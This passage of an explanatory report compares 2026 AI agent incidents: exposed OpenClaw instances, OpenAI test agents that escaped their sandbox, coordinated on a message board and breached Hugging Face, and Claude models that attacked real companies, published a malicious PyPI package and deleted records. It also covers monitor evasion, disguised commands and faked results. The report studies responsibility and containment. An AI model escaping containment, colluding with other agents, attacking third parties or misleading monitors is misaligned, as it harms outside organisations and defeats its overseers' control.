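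Later counts are higher but vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* cites a count of 40,214 from the security company SecurityScorecard. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reports more than 135,000 by 12 February. Claw Times, relaying a VentureBeat interview from a security conference, puts the total at roughly 500,000. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, cites a range of 65,000 to 180,000 in its notice *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, even though the notice appeared after an April patch.

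None of these figures is a count of people harmed. MITRE (2026) describes how a researcher showed what an intruder could do by finding hundreds of exposed control pages, reading login details for connected applications and taking full control of the container an agent ran in. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 installations in its data (1.4%) to earlier breach activity, but that correlation does not establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

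Users and the project share responsibility for the exposure. Tenable reports that researchers at the security company SlowMist and other firms found many users' control pages open to the internet without a password. It also describes a flaw in OpenClaw's code that could let outsiders bypass the login, so a password was not always enough. Constantinescu, summarising SecurityScorecard's analysis, also blames "convenience-first defaults".

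The April patch fixed four more flaws, including one in the software's sandbox. According to Claw Times, OpenClaw has no central way to update installations, so administrators have to update their own, and most had not. AWS could email the owners of open buckets, but an open-source project may not know who runs its software. These accounts of the repairs mention patches but no stricter default.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

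In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online and to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

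OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway.

The sandbox failed, and OpenAI had not applied several controls it already used elsewhere. It monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. The tests also ran without the instructions, classifiers and automated reviewer that protect its customers. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test.

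Staff had also seen warning signs. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the package service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents were using the rebuilt service to communicate again. The leaders handling the outage had not understood what the internal team's observations in May meant.

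#### Who paid and who made the repairs

Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. According to Axios, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. This slowed the response, and staff switched to an open model on their own machines. The attacking agents, by contrast, ran with reduced safeguards.

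Hugging Face could have prevented part of the damage, since the agents exploited flaws in its data processing. They also used login details that were publicly exposed. But unlike a company whose own agent goes wrong, Hugging Face had not chosen to run these agents. Most frameworks and contracts for agents divide duties between suppliers and customers, and give third parties like Hugging Face little to rely on.

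In July, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of the agents' activity. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

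JFrog, which makes the package service, also had flaws to fix, and Willison notes that the company's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and evaluation where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

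### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an evaluation company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open, so Claude did not have to defeat a sandbox to get out. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access.

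In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic said in a later assessment that it had also deleted records.

In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The package stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into its systems. Running the scanner in a sandbox with no useful credentials would have limited the damage, although the company could hardly have foreseen that an AI lab's test would cause it.

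Either Anthropic or Irregular could have checked the connection before the tests. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This gives the repair a clear owner, as CoSAI's framework recommends, but Anthropic took on that role after the harm had occurred.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the changes. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default. Before every evaluation, testers should verify this. They should also state which systems are in scope and confirm that each task can be solved. This last check addresses a problem at both OpenAI and Anthropic, where agents looked elsewhere when they could not complete the assigned task. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to these practices.

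#### A revised explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic at first accepted Claude's statements that the systems looked simulated, but later found that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it.

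To test this, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from different points and changed the evidence shown to the model. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model in the third incident had stopped on its own once it recognised a real target, but it continued the attack in most replays.

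The new explanation places more responsibility on Anthropic, as the lab that trained the model, and less on whoever configured the test. The configuration is still just as important, because Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented all of the incidents.

Agents also need clear limits when they are given internet access intentionally. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, authorised agents to attack a simulated network but did not tell them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during these tests, and Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in the institute's testing.

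### The European Commission's inquiry

In October 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, reports that the requests covered subjects including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

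*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Citing Bloomberg, it said formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, so whether it covers these tests is uncertain. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Timing may also matter, because the Act's duties for labs already applied at the time of the breaches, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only afterward, on 2 August 2026.

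A broad research exemption would leave a large gap, because labs reduce safeguards during testing to learn what a model can do. Tests therefore need strong containment more than ordinary use does. Whatever the Commission decides about the law, the companies accept that point in their reports.

### The four cases compared

| | Replit | OpenClaw | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or failed control | Separation of development and live data | Private control page; reliable login check | Isolation from the internet; monitoring | Isolation from the internet |
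| Who could have set it | Replit | Users; the project for its own flaws | OpenAI | Anthropic or Irregular |
| Who bore the loss | The customer | Users, where attackers got in | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | The outside organisations |
| Who made the repair | Replit; accounts differ on who recovered the data | The project, then each administrator | OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular, with affected organisations |
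| Did a default change? | Yes, databases separated automatically | Patches reported, but no new default | Yes, monitoring required for capable models | Yes, no internet access for cybersecurity tests |

Except in the OpenClaw case, most of the loss fell on people or organisations that could not have set the main missing control. Replit, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed a default only after learning of the harm.

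The table also includes both labs with large security staffs and hobbyists who may have installed OpenClaw at home. Despite their expertise, the labs made basic omissions, such as failing to check whether a test environment could reach the internet. But the table can't be used to judge who is more careful, because the labs were deliberately asking powerful models to attack computer systems, which is far more dangerous than ordinary use of an assistant.

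The companies' resources made a clearer difference after an incident. Anthropic could search its old records, and OpenAI could redirect staff and bring in outside investigators. A hobbyist whose OpenClaw passwords leak may have no useful logs and nobody to ask.

### What the reports cannot measure

Incident reports rarely include the number of agents that ran without causing harm. Anthropic's July report is a partial exception. It covers 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to break-ins. Anthropic had told Claude to attack something in these tests, so the rate cannot be applied to a coding agent updating a dependency.

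The July search also missed another break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged. Using a model as the reviewer is a possible weakness, since Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning could persuade an automated monitor that the environment was simulated.

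Many failures probably never become public. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, and might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not looked. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the records needed to establish what happened, and may not examine them unless an outsider prompts it to. A small company whose agent deletes a folder has even less reason to publish a report.

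METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. The 44 cases show that the problem recurs, but its frequency can't be determined without that tracking.

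It is also hard to know whether another control would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it improved that system during the investigation using what it had learned from the same incident, so the system may do worse on a new attack. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on-call staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

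Anthropic tested its controls against the three main incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three, while the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These results support using several controls together, but they cover only three incidents, and Anthropic was evaluating its own controls.

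Outside investigators reduce that conflict of interest but don't remove it. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its team worked on site for only six days, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and let OpenAI redact its report. METR also acknowledged that it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators, and that this had affected some decisions about wording and redactions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, so even complete logs may not be fully reliable. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives it at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information with its investigators.
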